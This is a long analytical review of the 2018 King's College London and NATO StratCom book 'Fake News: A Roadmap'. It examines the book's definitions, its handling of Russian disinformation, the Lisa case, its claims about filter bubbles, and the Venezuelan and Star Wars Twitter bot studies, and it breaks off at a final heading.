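# "Fake News: A Roadmap" (2018), by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and King's College London

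## Who wrote the book and how it came about

*Fake News: A Roadmap* is a free book about false information in the news, by Iona Allan, Jente Althuis and thirteen other master's students at King's College London. Two organisations paid for it and published it in January 2018: the King's Centre for Strategic Communications (the King's centre), part of the university's Department of War Studies, and the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Latvia (the Riga centre).

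Both centres work on strategic communications, the planned use of words, images and actions by a state or group to change what audiences think and do. Actions matter as much as words. Douglas Gray, who wrote the book's chapter on North Korea, treats a nuclear test as a message to foreign governments and to the regime's own people. Kierat Ranautta-Sambhi, writing on Daesh (also known as Islamic State), treats the supply of bread in Syrian towns similarly. None of the students fully defines the field, though Ranautta-Sambhi comes closest with a borrowed phrase on page 48, a "contest between truth claims".

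On page 18, Chelsea McManus and Celeste Michaud define disinformation as information that someone has manipulated to mislead, and misinformation as inaccurate information that results from an honest mistake or negligence. The difference lies in the sender's intent, so a fabricated report is disinformation when its inventor posts it but misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. The students count both as fake news. The British government later adopted a similar definition of disinformation but specified the motive as causing harm or making a political, personal or financial gain. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee welcomed that wording in *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019).

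### From the Ukraine crisis to the launch

Governments were worried about disinformation well before people called it fake news. On page 69 Althuis and her co-author Siri Strand describe a surge of counter-measures since the Ukraine crisis began in 2014 and the US presidential election of 2016. In April 2014 the Latvian authorities took the Russian state channel RTR Planeta off the air for three months, accusing it of war propaganda. In March 2015 the European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet, set up a task force to expose Russian disinformation. Alexander Averin, who wrote the chapter on Russia, says the task force's network includes more than 400 experts, journalists, officials and organisations in over 30 countries.

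Latvia and six other NATO members, including the United Kingdom, founded the Riga centre in 2014. Its sponsoring states provide its staff and money and direct its work through a steering committee. NATO accredits the centre and uses its research and training, but the centre is outside the alliance's chain of command. According to War Studies' *Event* (2018), a recording of the book's launch with a written introduction, the Riga centre and the centre at King's had been partners since 2015.

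McManus and Michaud searched Google Trends, which tracks how often people look a term up, and an archive of television news. They found that neither "fake news" nor "post-truth" (a label for politics in which facts count for less than emotion and existing belief) was part of popular discussion before the US election of November 2016. Within months President Trump was using "fake news", a term for invented stories, to dismiss real reporting by *The New York Times*, NBC and CNN. The House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into fake news in January 2017 and relaunched it that autumn after a general election interrupted it.

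The publishers give this muddle as the reason for the book. They write in the foreword that a group of students on the strategic communications master's programme decided in the summer of 2017 to bring some clarity to the discussion. According to War Studies, the two centres were looking for new ways to cooperate and encouraged the students to try. Both accounts may well be true, though the second makes the project look less spontaneous.

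The work went quickly. The students' notes record visits to web pages from June to October 2017. Some editing must have continued after that, because Mitchell Ilbury calls Robert Mugabe the "former" president of Zimbabwe on page 31, and Mugabe did not resign until 21 November. The imprint is dated January 2018. The two centres launched the book at a panel event in London on 28 February. Neville Bolt, the director of the King's centre, and Jānis Sārts, the director of the Riga centre, opened the event, and Alex Aiken, the head of the British government's communications service, chaired a discussion with the two editors.

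### The authors and the ten Routes

Althuis and Leonie Haiden edited the book, and both wrote chapters. The authors call each chapter a "Route", to match the "Roadmap" in the title.

| Route | Pages | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–13 | Leonie Haiden | How populist politics and fake news are connected |
| 2 | 14–20 | Chelsea McManus and Celeste Michaud | The history and meaning of "fake news" and "post-truth" |
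| 3 | 21–27 | Erin Duffy and Kierat Ranautta-Sambhi | Philosophical theories of truth, and standards of evidence |
| 4 | 28–33 | Mitchell Ilbury | When political leaders may lie |
| 5 | 34–40 | Sarah Dooley and Emma Moore, with Alexander Averin | Digital media, algorithms and automated accounts |
| 6 | 41–46 | Leonie Haiden | Whether trust in governments and the media has collapsed |
| 7 | 48–52 | Kierat Ranautta-Sambhi | How Daesh adjusts its claims to absolute truth |
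| 8 | 53–58 | Douglas Gray | The grain of truth in North Korean propaganda |
| 9 | 59–67 | Alexander Averin | Russian information warfare, and Russia's own view of it |
| 10 | 68–77 | Jente Althuis and Siri Strand | Measures against fake news, and their drawbacks |

Twelve people have bylines on the Routes. The foreword also lists Iona Allan, Giulia Conci and Natalia Kantovich as authors, but they have no byline on any Route, and the foreword does not describe what they contributed. Allan comes first in the author list, and so in many citations, because the list is alphabetical.

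The foreword also thanks Neville Bolt, David Betz, Nicholas Michelsen, Nicholas O'Shaughnessy, John Williams, Francesca Granelli, Andrea Berger, Victoria Preston and Sophia Krauel of the King's centre for advice and support, along with Sārts, Linda Curika and Benjamin Heap of the Riga centre. Anna Reynolds edited the text. Haiden and Gray both rely on the work of O'Shaughnessy, a scholar of propaganda, to explain how propaganda works.

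King's College London's *Fake news* (2018) reports that both editors had finished their master's degrees and become doctoral researchers at King's centre by the time of the launch. They told the university that they had been overwhelmed by the interest from businesses, government and NATO.

The book has 127 pages, the last 50 of which contain 406 endnotes and a bibliography. It is a review of other people's work. The students ran no surveys or experiments and interviewed nobody; the closest they came to gathering their own data was searching Google Trends and the television archive. Their sources vary a good deal in quality. They use journal articles and scholarly books, but also a lot of journalism from 2016 and 2017, and seven of the 59 notes in Route 10 refer to a single *Guardian* article in which experts proposed remedies for Facebook. The book also shows signs of haste. For example,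 McManus and Michaud refer the reader to Route 4 for the philosophy of truth, which is in Route 3.

None of this is a serious fault in a student book written in a few months on a wide subject. But it means that a factual claim in the book is only as good as the source in its endnote, so readers should check that source before relying on the claim.

### How far it is NATO's book

On the imprint page, the publishers describe the book as a product of the Riga centre, made for NATO, its members and its partners. They also state that the views are the authors' own, "in their private capacity", and that the Riga centre is "independent from NATO". These statements are compatible, but seeing why requires knowing what a centre of excellence is.

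The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which NATO accredits and a group of NATO members runs, paid part of the book's cost and published it. Nothing in the book commits NATO to anything. King's described the arrangement less accurately, announcing on 28 February that its students had "published a book jointly with NATO". A week later, King's College London (2018) repeated that they had "collaborated with NATO".

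It is harder to judge whether the money shaped the contents. Several passages make points that NATO's press office would not have asked for. Ilbury argues that leaders sometimes ought to lie. Averin gives several pages to Russian complaints about Western media, and on page 64 he asks what makes the BBC's reporting trustworthy but not that of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Althuis and Strand doubt that governments should always respond to fake news.

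However, the students drew largely on ideas from their publishers' own circles. Averin's account of Russian methods relies heavily on a handbook from the NATO Defense College and on articles from the Riga centre's journal, *Defence Strategic Communications*, though he also cites Russian authors. Althuis and Strand include the Riga centre in their list of institutions that help NATO members counter foreign disinformation, without reminding readers that it is publishing their book. The disclaimer seems honest, but the centre still has a professional interest in the idea that disinformation is a security problem.

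### Was it the "first definitive" study?

King's College London called the book the "first definitive analysis" of fake news in the announcement of 28 February and the "first definitive study" a week later. *King's students launch book on Fake News* (2018), a King's press release, calls it the "first comprehensive publication" on the subject. The press release also calls King's centre "the leading global centre" in its field, while the book's imprint says only that the centre "aims to be" one. King's descriptions of the book are therefore probably somewhat inflated too.

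The dates do not support the claim that the book was "first". The students' bibliography lists many earlier works. In February 2015, Craig Silverman wrote a long report for Columbia Journalism School on how news websites spread and debunk rumours. In 2017, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow published their study of fake news in the 2016 election, and that May the Shorenstein Center at Harvard published an agenda for research and action. James Ball and Matthew d'Ancona had also published books on post-truth. Parliament's science office issued a briefing on online information and fake news in July 2017, and the Council of Europe published a long report that September, but the bibliography lists neither.

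Another King's research centre, the Centre for the Study of Media, Communication and Power, had already made three points that also appear in the book. Its *Submission to* the Commons inquiry (2017) argued that fake news had no consistent definition, that it was not new, and that there was little evidence about its scale or effects. Martin Moore, the centre's director, wrote the 13-page paper, and the committee published it in April 2017, before the students had started.

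"Definitive" is also hard to defend, because the students do not claim it. On page 76 Althuis and Strand describe research on the impact of fake news, and on the effectiveness of countering it, as "limited if not contradictory". "Comprehensive" is easier to defend. The book covers theories of truth, the ethics of lying, and the propaganda of Daesh and North Korea, a wider range than most writing on fake news attempted in 2017. This breadth is probably its main distinction, but it limits the book's depth, and no Route is longer than ten pages.

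### The summary sent to Parliament

King's also announced that an executive summary of the book had gone to the Commons inquiry into fake news. The press release is vaguer and says that "issues discussed in the book" had gone to the committee.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's interim report, *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, published in July 2018, does not list the summary as evidence. It lists 79 written submissions to the original inquiry and 75 to the relaunched one, but none from King's centre, the Riga centre or either editor. The only entry from King's College London is Moore's paper. The final report, published in February 2019, has a longer list for the relaunched inquiry, also with no entry under King's, Haiden or NATO.

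The summary does not appear in the interim report's list of evidence, but this does not show that King's was wrong. The list's reference numbers for the relaunched inquiry run up to 95, with 20 missing, and the committee warns that the numbering may not be complete. The committee may have received the summary and chosen not to publish it, perhaps because the book was already public. Commons committees generally ask for evidence that has not appeared elsewhere.

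The committee cited the book in its interim report, in a footnote on page 7, to support the statement that the term "fake news" became widely used in 2016 but first appeared in the United States in the late nineteenth century. The footnote gets the names of both publishers slightly wrong. The committee's expert adviser, Charles Kriel, was an associate fellow at King's centre, but neither report contains evidence that he brought the book to the members' attention.

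## How the book defines fake news and links it to security

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee drew on the history in Route 2 of the book. Route 2 begins in 1674, when Charles II issued a proclamation to restrain "false news" and "licentious talking of matters of state". McManus and Michaud connect the proclamation with the partisan pamphlets of the English Civil War and with the censorship that returned after 1660. People kept using the term "false news" until the nineteenth century.

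Much of the history is about money. In the 1890s William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* competed for readers in the heyday of "yellow journalism", which relied on faked interviews, misleading headlines and doctored photographs. Rumours sent by telegraph had helped to cause a financial panic in 1873, and a New York state senator, John C. Jacobs, proposed a bill in response that would have made publishing false news a crime, but it did not pass. In 2016 teenagers in Macedonia earned advertising revenue by sharing pro-Trump articles on Facebook.

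This is enough to show that false news is old, but the case for an equally old "post-truth" is weaker. It rests on an 1830 book by the physician John Abercrombie. In the two passages the students quote, Abercrombie writes that statesmen try to control the emotions of the masses and that such efforts may disappoint, but he does not discuss contempt for facts.

McManus and Michaud also write that Charles II condemned the act of spreading false news, whereas President Trump uses the term "fake news" to discredit whole news organisations. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because Charles's proclamation also restrained "licentious talking" about the state, and such talk could be true.

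### A narrow definition that turns out wide

Researchers had already offered several definitions of fake news by 2017. Allcott and Gentzkow limited it to articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false" and could mislead readers. The Shorenstein Center counted any misinformation with "the trappings of traditional news media". Irina Khaldarova and Mervi Pantti, who studied the conflict in Ukraine, argued that fake news often takes the form of propaganda made as entertainment.

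McManus and Michaud say the term "fake news" is best defined narrowly, because a label for everything from false advertising to unwelcome opinions would be meaningless. But on page 19 they define it as "the dissemination of false information via media channels", whether deliberate or not. This is much broader than Allcott and Gentzkow's definition and would include honest mistakes, such as a newspaper misprinting a football score.

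The students' reason is that a false claim can affect its audience equally whatever the sender intended. That is a fair reason for anyone studying what readers believe, but it is less useful to a government deciding how to respond, since a careless reporter and a hostile intelligence service call for different treatment. The students also sound more certain here than they do a page earlier, where they call the link between intent and effect a difficult question and leave it for Route 10.

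The exclusion of satire contradicts the definition more plainly. The students leave out programmes such as *The Daily Show* because their makers want to entertain, not deceive. But the definition does not require an intention to deceive, so a televised satirical report containing false information ought to count as fake news. The students also distinguish propaganda from fake news partly by its sender, which the definition does not mention either. They argue that states have traditionally controlled propaganda, while fake news comes from both states and private parties.

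Requiring an intention to mislead would fix most of this. Satire and honest errors would no longer count as fake news, and someone who innocently shared an invented story would be spreading fake news that someone else had made. But intent is hard to prove, especially when the author is anonymous. Much of the rest of the book reads as if the definition included this requirement. For example, Haiden writes in Route 1 about the strategic goals of "fake news or disinformation campaigns", and an honest mistake has no strategic goal.

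### The four goals, and whom to believe

Haiden lists four such goals on page 8:

- **Profit.** Sensational stories cost little to make and attract readers, as the Macedonian teenagers found.
- **Damage to an opponent.** Her example is the invented story that Hillary Clinton, her husband and her campaign manager ran a child sex ring from a Washington pizza parlour.
- **"Exclusionary" communication.** A politician builds a shared picture of the world that leaves no room for contrary facts, and so shuts down discussion. Haiden points to the 2016 US campaign, when even journalists' Twitter networks rarely included pro-Trump voices.
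- **"Inclusionary" communication.** A politician tells people who feel ignored that their own experience and feelings are better guides than expertise. Norbert Hofer, the far-right candidate for the Austrian presidency in 2016, campaigned "with heart and soul" against an academic.

The last two examples describe populist rhetoric rather than fake news. Hofer's slogan cannot be false, and the Twitter data show that the audience was divided, but not that anyone lied to it. Route 3, by Duffy and Ranautta-Sambhi, has a better example of the exclusionary kind. In a 2016 Ipsos survey, French respondents guessed on average that 31% of the population was Muslim, when the true figure was 7.5%. Such an inflated number fits easily into a story about Muslims "taking over". Haiden also concedes that the two strategies overlap, since a movement that embraces "ordinary people" usually needs an outsider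 to define them against.

Her main argument holds despite these problems. She argues that truth still matters, but that populists dispute who may be a source of it. She says they present scientists, journalists and academics as an elite that uses statistics to keep its position, and personal experience as a more honest authority. She names Trump, Narendra Modi, Rodrigo Duterte, Nigel Farage, Matteo Salvini and Marine Le Pen as politicians who do this, though she gives no evidence for each case. She attributes their appeal to inequality, uncertainty and weak representation. In one British survey, 56% of respondents said no party represented them adequately.

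Route 3 relates this dispute to two philosophical theories of truth. Under the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts, while under the coherence theory it is true if it fits with a set of other propositions. Duffy and Ranautta-Sambhi think the post-truth debate has leaned towards coherence, and the French figures show the danger of judging a claim by how well it fits what one already believes. The book's definition of fake news depends on the correspondence theory, because "false information" has to be false about something.

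### Russia and "information confrontation"

The link to security comes mainly from Route 9. Soviet intelligence had long practised "active measures", such as spreading the false story that the United States created AIDS as a weapon. Averin argues that the Russian state now goes further and treats "information confrontation" as a permanent activity, in peace and war, whatever its relations with the other side. He says Western governments think of information warfare as a short-term wartime operation. If he is right, a foreign broadcast can be a hostile act even in peacetime, and news becomes a matter for defence ministries.

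Averin then turns to "reflexive control", an idea the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. One side studies how its opponent thinks, then shapes what the opponent sees so that the opponent willingly makes choices that suit the first side. His example is Ukraine in 2014, where Russia portrayed pro-European demonstrations as a fascist coup. Western observers suggest that this stirred Soviet loyalties in some regions and reassured Crimeans that they were safer with Russia.

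Crimea is not a very good example of reflexive control, which is supposed to lead an opponent into a bad decision. Russia wanted to win the Crimeans over, which is the aim of ordinary propaganda. The idea of reflexive control is also hard to test, because an analyst can describe almost any response as the one Moscow wanted. Averin himself says that success is very hard to measure when a campaign draws on feelings people already have.

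Averin says reflexive control works best in a "permissive environment", where foreign audiences already find Russian accounts believable and so object less to Russian actions. To create one, Russia uses the broadcasters RT and Sputnik and paid commenters, and exploits existing grievances such as anger about immigration. He says Russian strategists try to frame debates more than to promote particular stories. A slanted but accurate report about immigration could help to build a permissive environment, but it would not be fake news under the definition in Route 2.

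Routes 7 and 8 help explain why propaganda persuades, but they too deal largely with things other than false news. Ranautta-Sambhi shows how Daesh coped when a prophecy failed. It had promised an apocalyptic victory at the Syrian town of Dabiq, lost the town to rebels in October 2016, and then said this had been only a minor battle before the great one. Gray argues that North Korean propaganda grows from a "kernel of truth", including the destruction of the country by American bombing in the Korean War, and that the ruling elite believes much of it. A prophecy like Daesh's is hard to check, and the North Korean material includes memories of bombing that may be accurate and nuclear tests that are real events.

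### What the Liza story did to Angela Merkel

Averin gives the most space to a case that does involve a false story. On 16 January 2016 Russia's Channel 1 reported that refugees in Germany had beaten and raped a Russian-speaking girl, whom the book calls Liza and the German press Lisa. The Berlin police said they had found no evidence of this. Russian media, Russian speakers in Germany and Russian officials nevertheless accused the German government of a cover-up. On 26 January the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said it was clear that the girl had not disappeared for 30 hours voluntarily (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Chancellor Merkel's spokesman replied that it was impermissible to use the case politically.

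The girl invented this story, and Russian officials and media then exploited and prolonged it, although Averin treats it as a Russian fabrication. According to DW's *Man found guilty of abusing "Lisa" who fabricated rape story* (2017), the 13-year-old had run away, stayed with a 19-year-old friend and told her parents that three men had kidnapped her. She later admitted the lie. During the investigation, the authorities learned that another man had had sex with her some months before, and a Berlin court convicted him of child abuse in June 2017. DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, found the pro-Kremlin site News-Front using this separate charge to argue that the press had hidden the truth all along.

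On page 66 Averin writes that the story contributed to Merkel's ratings "plummeting to a five-year low". His endnote cites *Poll*, by Scholz (2016), a news report published on 1 September 2016, more than seven months after the story. Scholz reported that 45% of Germans were satisfied with Merkel's work, the lowest share since 2011, and did not mention Liza. Merkel's rating in the same monthly survey, conducted for the broadcaster ARD, had changed a great deal in the meantime.

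| Survey in 2016 | Satisfied with Merkel |
|---|---|
| January | 58% |
| February | 46% |
| March | 54% |
| July | 59% |
| August | 47% |
| September | 45% |
| October | 54% |

Merkel's approval rating had recovered by the spring, according to DW's *Merkel's approval ratings improve* (2016). It then fell 12 points between July and August, after several attacks by men who had applied for asylum, DW reported. It fell another two points in the September survey that Averin's note relies on, for which Daily Sabah's *Germany's satisfaction with Merkel dips ahead of votes* (2016) gave a margin of error of up to 3.1 points. By October it was back at 54%, according to DW's *Support for Merkel rebounds in latest poll* (2016).

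The February poll would have been better evidence. Hallam (2016), in *Poll*, reported a 12-point fall, also to the lowest level since 2011, barely a week after Lavrov spoke. But the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve had happened only a month before, and 81% of respondents thought the government did not have the refugee situation under control. Hallam attributed the fall to those fears and did not mention the girl. The Liza story may have added to them, but the polls cannot show how much, and the one Averin cites does not support his claim.

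The effect on officials is much easier to find. Carnegie Endowment (2017) described the case as the incident "most prominently etched in the German government's memory". A paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy (2016), a German government institution, discussed what a strategic communications team could have done about it and rejected some analysts' view that such disinformation had little impact. Meister (2016), in *The "Lisa case"*, treated it in NATO's magazine as a Russian attack on a leading supporter of sanctions. In April 2016, Lincoln Daily News reported that NATO officials were talking about the "weaponization of information". Wehner (2017), in *Hacking, propaganda and electoral manipulation*, was less alarmed, and took Russian interference seriously but suspected that Europe, having long overlooked it, might now be exaggerating it.

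### Doubts within the book

Several of the students see a different danger. At the end of Route 2, McManus and Michaud warn that governments may base policy on limited evidence. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for which they say the Bush administration itself manipulated intelligence.

In Route 6, Haiden questions the belief that fake news thrives because trust has collapsed. The public relations firm Edelman had reported that only 41% of its respondents trusted governments and 43% the media. Haiden doubts that such figures measure a crisis, because people mean different things by "government" and a sceptical citizen may be a good watchdog. Surveys in Asia have also found less support for the political system in democratic Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than under some authoritarian governments. She warns that constant talk of crisis can make people feel insecure and so create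 the crisis it describes, and she compares this with the gloom of Britain between the wars. Her warning applies equally to talk of information warfare, though she does not say so.

The Russian officials and scholars whom Averin quotes accuse the West of the same thing. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, says that Western media spread disinformation about Russia, and has invited the United Nations to develop a strategy against it. Some Russian scholars see the uprisings in former Soviet republics and the Arab countries as evidence of what foreign information campaigns can do. Averin finds the Russian and Western accounts "strikingly similar", since each side presents itself as the victim. But similar complaints may not be equally justified, and the fabrications he documents are mostly Russian. His notes include a Russian state television story about a small boy being nailed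 to a board in Ukraine, an event that independent sources say never happened. He ends by telling readers not to conclude that truth is merely interpretation.

Route 4, in which Ilbury defends lying, is the most awkward for a security argument. While President Carter's government was preparing to rescue the American hostages in Iran, his press secretary, Jody Powell, told a reporter that there was no chance of a mission. Telling the truth might have got the hostages and the soldiers killed. Ilbury thinks the lie was justified, and even the reporter said afterwards that he could not argue with it. But a false statement that a government deliberately plants in the press is disinformation by the definition in Route 2. If Ilbury is right, national security is sometimes a reason to spread fake news. He admits the difficulty that the liar usually decides whether the lie is necessary, and he uses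 Watergate to show how that can go wrong.

### What officials say now

The term "fake news" was already losing favour when the book appeared. On 31 October 2017 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, announced a report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who refused to use the term. According to First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, a summary of their work, they found it "woefully inadequate" and objected that politicians had turned it against news organisations they disliked. They kept "misinformation" and "disinformation", separating the two by whether the sender means harm, and added "mal-information", which the Council of Europe's *Tackling disinformation in the global media environment* explains as genuine information shared to cause harm. The obvious example is a hacked and published private email, which the students' definition cannot cover because the email is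 real.

The European Commission set up an expert group on fake news in January 2018. The *Final report of the High Level Expert Group on Fake News*, published that March, defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed and promoted to intentionally cause public harm or to make a profit. The definition leaves out honest mistakes, and the experts expressly excluded satire. In July, a House of Commons select committee recommended that the British government reject the term "fake news" because people now used it for any statement they did not like, as quoted in SCL's *Commons Select Committee's Interim Report on Disinformation and 'fake news'*. The government agreed to say "disinformation" instead, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

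The EU's diplomatic service later adopted the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) for a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, mostly legal, that threatens political processes or values. The definition does not require falsehood, so an investigator looks for conduct such as fake accounts, hidden sponsors and coordinated posting, and need not decide whether each post is true. This definition suits Averin's material better than the one in Route 2, because a permissive environment can consist largely of opinions and selected facts.

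The new term has not replaced the old ones. LibMod, a Berlin think tank, discusses FIMI as one of several "hybrid threats" in *Russian FIMI in Germany*, part of a five-country study funded by the German foreign ministry. ISD's *Russian disinformation threatens upcoming German elections* (2026) used both "disinformation" and "influence operation" to describe inauthentic posts that researchers found targeting candidates in German regional elections. People still say "fake news" in conversation, too. In The Irish Times' *How Putin is undermining western power through propaganda and sabotage* (2025), Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former head of NATO intelligence, used it to describe an RT video in which actors salute a photograph of Ukraine's president with "Heil Zelenskiy". He said he did not know what impact the video had had or how many people believed it.

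That uncertainty strengthens the main objection to treating false speech as a security matter. Governments have wide powers over security threats, and if nobody can measure the harm, it is hard to say when using those powers against speech is justified. Democracy Digest's *Disinformation's threat to elections demands multi-dimensional approach* reported that the EU's experts warned governments in 2018 not to interfere with free expression. In the United States the objection became policy in April 2025, when the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation and interference, the successor to a centre that Route 10 describes. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused the office of censoring Americans.

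A definition based on conduct answers part of the objection, because it lets a government act against a network of fake accounts without ruling on whether their posts are true. The definition helps less with people who sincerely repeat what the network spreads. In January 2016, some of the Russian speakers in Germany who accused the government of a cover-up presumably believed that refugees had raped a child. They were wrong and useful to Moscow, but they were also residents of a democracy complaining about its police.

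## What the book says about algorithms, bots and automated detection

Route 5 is about how false stories reach people. Sarah Dooley and Emma Moore, writing with Averin, think that lying is as old as ever but that the new media suit it unusually well. Their argument has five steps:

1. Newspapers and broadcasters used to send one message to a large audience that could not easily reply. On the internet almost anyone can publish to anyone, so a one-to-many system has become a many-to-many one.
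2. Press owners, editors and governments therefore lost much of their power as gatekeepers, the people who filter information before the public sees it.
3. Online platforms took over as gatekeepers. They use algorithms, the rules a computer follows, to choose what each user sees.
4. The algorithms predict from personal data what a user will like. This produces "filter bubbles", Eli Pariser's term for the narrowed range of information that results, and strengthens "echo chambers", in which people mostly meet views they already hold.
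5. Bots, which are accounts run by software, target these divided groups and help them to grow.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they seem to conflict with the fourth. The students say on page 35 that internet users encounter more viewpoints than before, but on page 37 that companies separate them from contradictory ones. Both claims could be true of different people or subjects, but the students do not say which.

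The fourth step also combines two causes. Software may put people in an echo chamber, or they may create one by choosing friends and newspapers they agree with. Dooley and Moore mention both and say that companies make the second tendency worse. The size of that effect matters, because changing an algorithm would do little about an echo chamber that people have built for themselves. Their examples of algorithmic selection are advertisements for jeans, prefilled Google searches and suggested Airbnb locations, none of which is news.

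Their main political evidence is an analysis of the 2016 US election that Yochai Benkler and colleagues published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2017. It describes a network of hyper-partisan websites, mostly on the right, that reinforced each other's misleading stories. The students report this asymmetry but do not notice how badly it fits their argument. As Benkler and his colleagues pointed out, Democrats and Republicans used the same Facebook, so if technology were the main cause, the two sides should have looked much alike.

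The other cases are less well supported. The students say the French media managed to address false information in the 2017 election, but their endnote cites a newspaper article about Russian "Facebook spies" watching Emmanuel Macron. They give no source for their claim that many voters in the Brexit referendum formed their opinions in isolated groups.

*Fake News: A Roadmap* adds on page 40 that "similar events" have occurred in Ukraine, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. North Korea does not belong on this list. A filter bubble requires a platform that collects personal data and chooses among competing sources. The North Korean state has no need to personalise the news because it can forbid competing sources, and the book says on page 47 that the Kim regime operates in "a completely controlled media space".

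### What happens when researchers change the feed

Andrew Guess and colleagues have since tested the fourth step. During the 2020 US election, they worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic one. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that after three months these users' polarisation and political knowledge had not measurably changed. The users had also seen more content from untrustworthy sources, so the algorithm had apparently been limiting their exposure to it.

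In the same year, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published a study of 23,377 Facebook users in *Nature*. About half of what the median user saw came from politically like-minded sources. The researchers cut such content by about a third for a random group and found no measurable effect on the group's political attitudes. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the echo chamber claim, and it gave the claim little support.

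Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found more of an effect on users' political views. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days. Users who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party about two points more warmly on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it lower by a similar amount. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who were switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues, but those who were switched away from it did not become less so, probably because they had already begun to follow conservative activists.

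These two results show that algorithms can change opinions, but they are not really about filter bubbles. A filter bubble should make liberals more firmly liberal, whereas Piccardi's users reacted to hostility and Gauthier's moved in one direction. The null results from Facebook are also limited, because three months during a fierce election may be too short to undo years of habit, and everyone else in the country kept the usual feed.

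Whether researchers find echo chambers depends partly on how they look for them. David Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2025. Studies that mapped who interacts with whom tended to find echo chambers, while those that asked about or recorded all the media people used tended not to. This makes sense, since a person who argues only with friends on X can still watch the evening news.

### The bots of Venezuela

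For the last step, Dooley and Moore rely mostly on two studies of Twitter, and they misreport both. On page 37 they write that political bots in Venezuela were responsible for "impression management" and manipulating public opinion.

Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, collected 11,796 tweets posted between January and May 2015 by six politicians, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition. They then gathered 205,077 retweets of the more popular posts and noted which application had sent each one. They attributed a retweet to a bot if it came from a service such as Botize, which people use to automate their accounts.

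About 2% of the retweets came from bots. The share ranged from 0.4% for Tareck El Aissami, a governor from the ruling party, to 4.4% for Leopoldo López, a jailed opposition leader. The abstract says only "less than 10 percent", which the students misreport as bots retweeting fewer than 10% of the politicians' tweets. That is a different quantity, because a single bot could retweet everything a president posts and still account for a tiny share of his retweets.

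Forelle and colleagues found that bots publicised leaders' appearances at events and their dealings with foreign statesmen, which the researchers called "impression management", more than they attacked opponents or spread misinformation. Most of this activity was therefore not fake news under the book's definition. Some of it may not even have been deceptive, since several automated accounts bore the names of local branches of López's party, and the researchers thought the party was probably behind them. Despite its title, the paper did not measure public opinion.

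The 2% figure is rough because the method misses any bot that uses an ordinary application, and Twitter released only the latest 100 retweets of each post. The researchers also expected different results in a crisis or an election. But the students had few alternatives to this figure. Howard explained in *Twitter Needs a "Terms of Sharing"* that his team did the work because he found no good study of the impact of bots in Venezuela, and that there were few systematic studies of political botnets anywhere.

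### The Star Wars botnet

The students cite their second study for the claim that detection methods are "profoundly limited" against sophisticated bots, including those that exist purely to manipulate public opinion. Detection was poor in that study, but the bots were crude and did almost nothing.

Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, describe finding the botnet by accident. They had taken a random 1% sample of Twitter user IDs and were mapping where 6 million English-speaking users had tweeted from. The map showed two rectangles, over North America and Europe, filled with tweets from seas, deserts and frozen land. Many of these tweets were fragments of *Star Wars* novels, often cut off mid-word. Someone had programmed the accounts to claim random locations, perhaps to make them look more genuine.

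The two researchers then trained a simple program on the vocabulary of 3,000 of these accounts and 9,000 ordinary ones. They used it to find 356,957 bots, all created within a few weeks in the summer of 2013.

In testing, the program misjudged only 17 of the 12,000 accounts. The bots were easy to recognise once somebody knew what to look for, but hard to notice in the first place. They had survived for more than three years because they posted rarely, quoted human-written prose, and avoided the links and mentions that detectors used as warning signs. A follow-up paper, *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (2017), also cites the accidental discovery as a sign that existing methods are limited. Echeverria and Zhou doubted that a general bot detector was possible, because they knew of no distinguishing feature that a bot's owner could not change.

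Their test also shows why mass detection is risky. The program wrongly flagged only 13 of the 9,000 ordinary users, but at the same error rate it would have wrongly flagged about 20,000 of the 14 million accounts in the range they searched. They reduced this risk by first discarding every account with too many tweets or followers, or with tweets from anything but a Windows phone, a filter that worked for this botnet but would be useless against most others.

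The size of the botnet is weak evidence of its influence. None of the bots had posted more than 11 tweets, and together they had posted 2.4 million, at a time when Twitter users were posting about 500 million a day. Echeverria and Zhou list manipulating opinion as one of the things such bots could do if their owner reactivated them, but they did not observe it. They thought the owner had probably already sold some of the bots as fake followers.

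The Riga centre later tested this market by buying fake engagement itself. *Falling Behind* (2019) reports that 300 euros bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchases were still online. The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% were still active three weeks afterwards. The centre has repeated the exercise several times. It is good evidence that platforms were bad at removing fake engagement, but it cannot show whether bought likes changed anyone's mind. Most of the buyers the centre identified were commercial.

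Inconsistent terminology makes this subject harder to understand. Echeverria and Zhou use "botnet" to mean a group of accounts under one owner, while Althuis and Strand define it on page 73 as a network of hijacked computers. According to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, academics, journalists and policymakers often use such terms interchangeably, for anything from automated accounts to web scrapers.

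### 135 comments a shift

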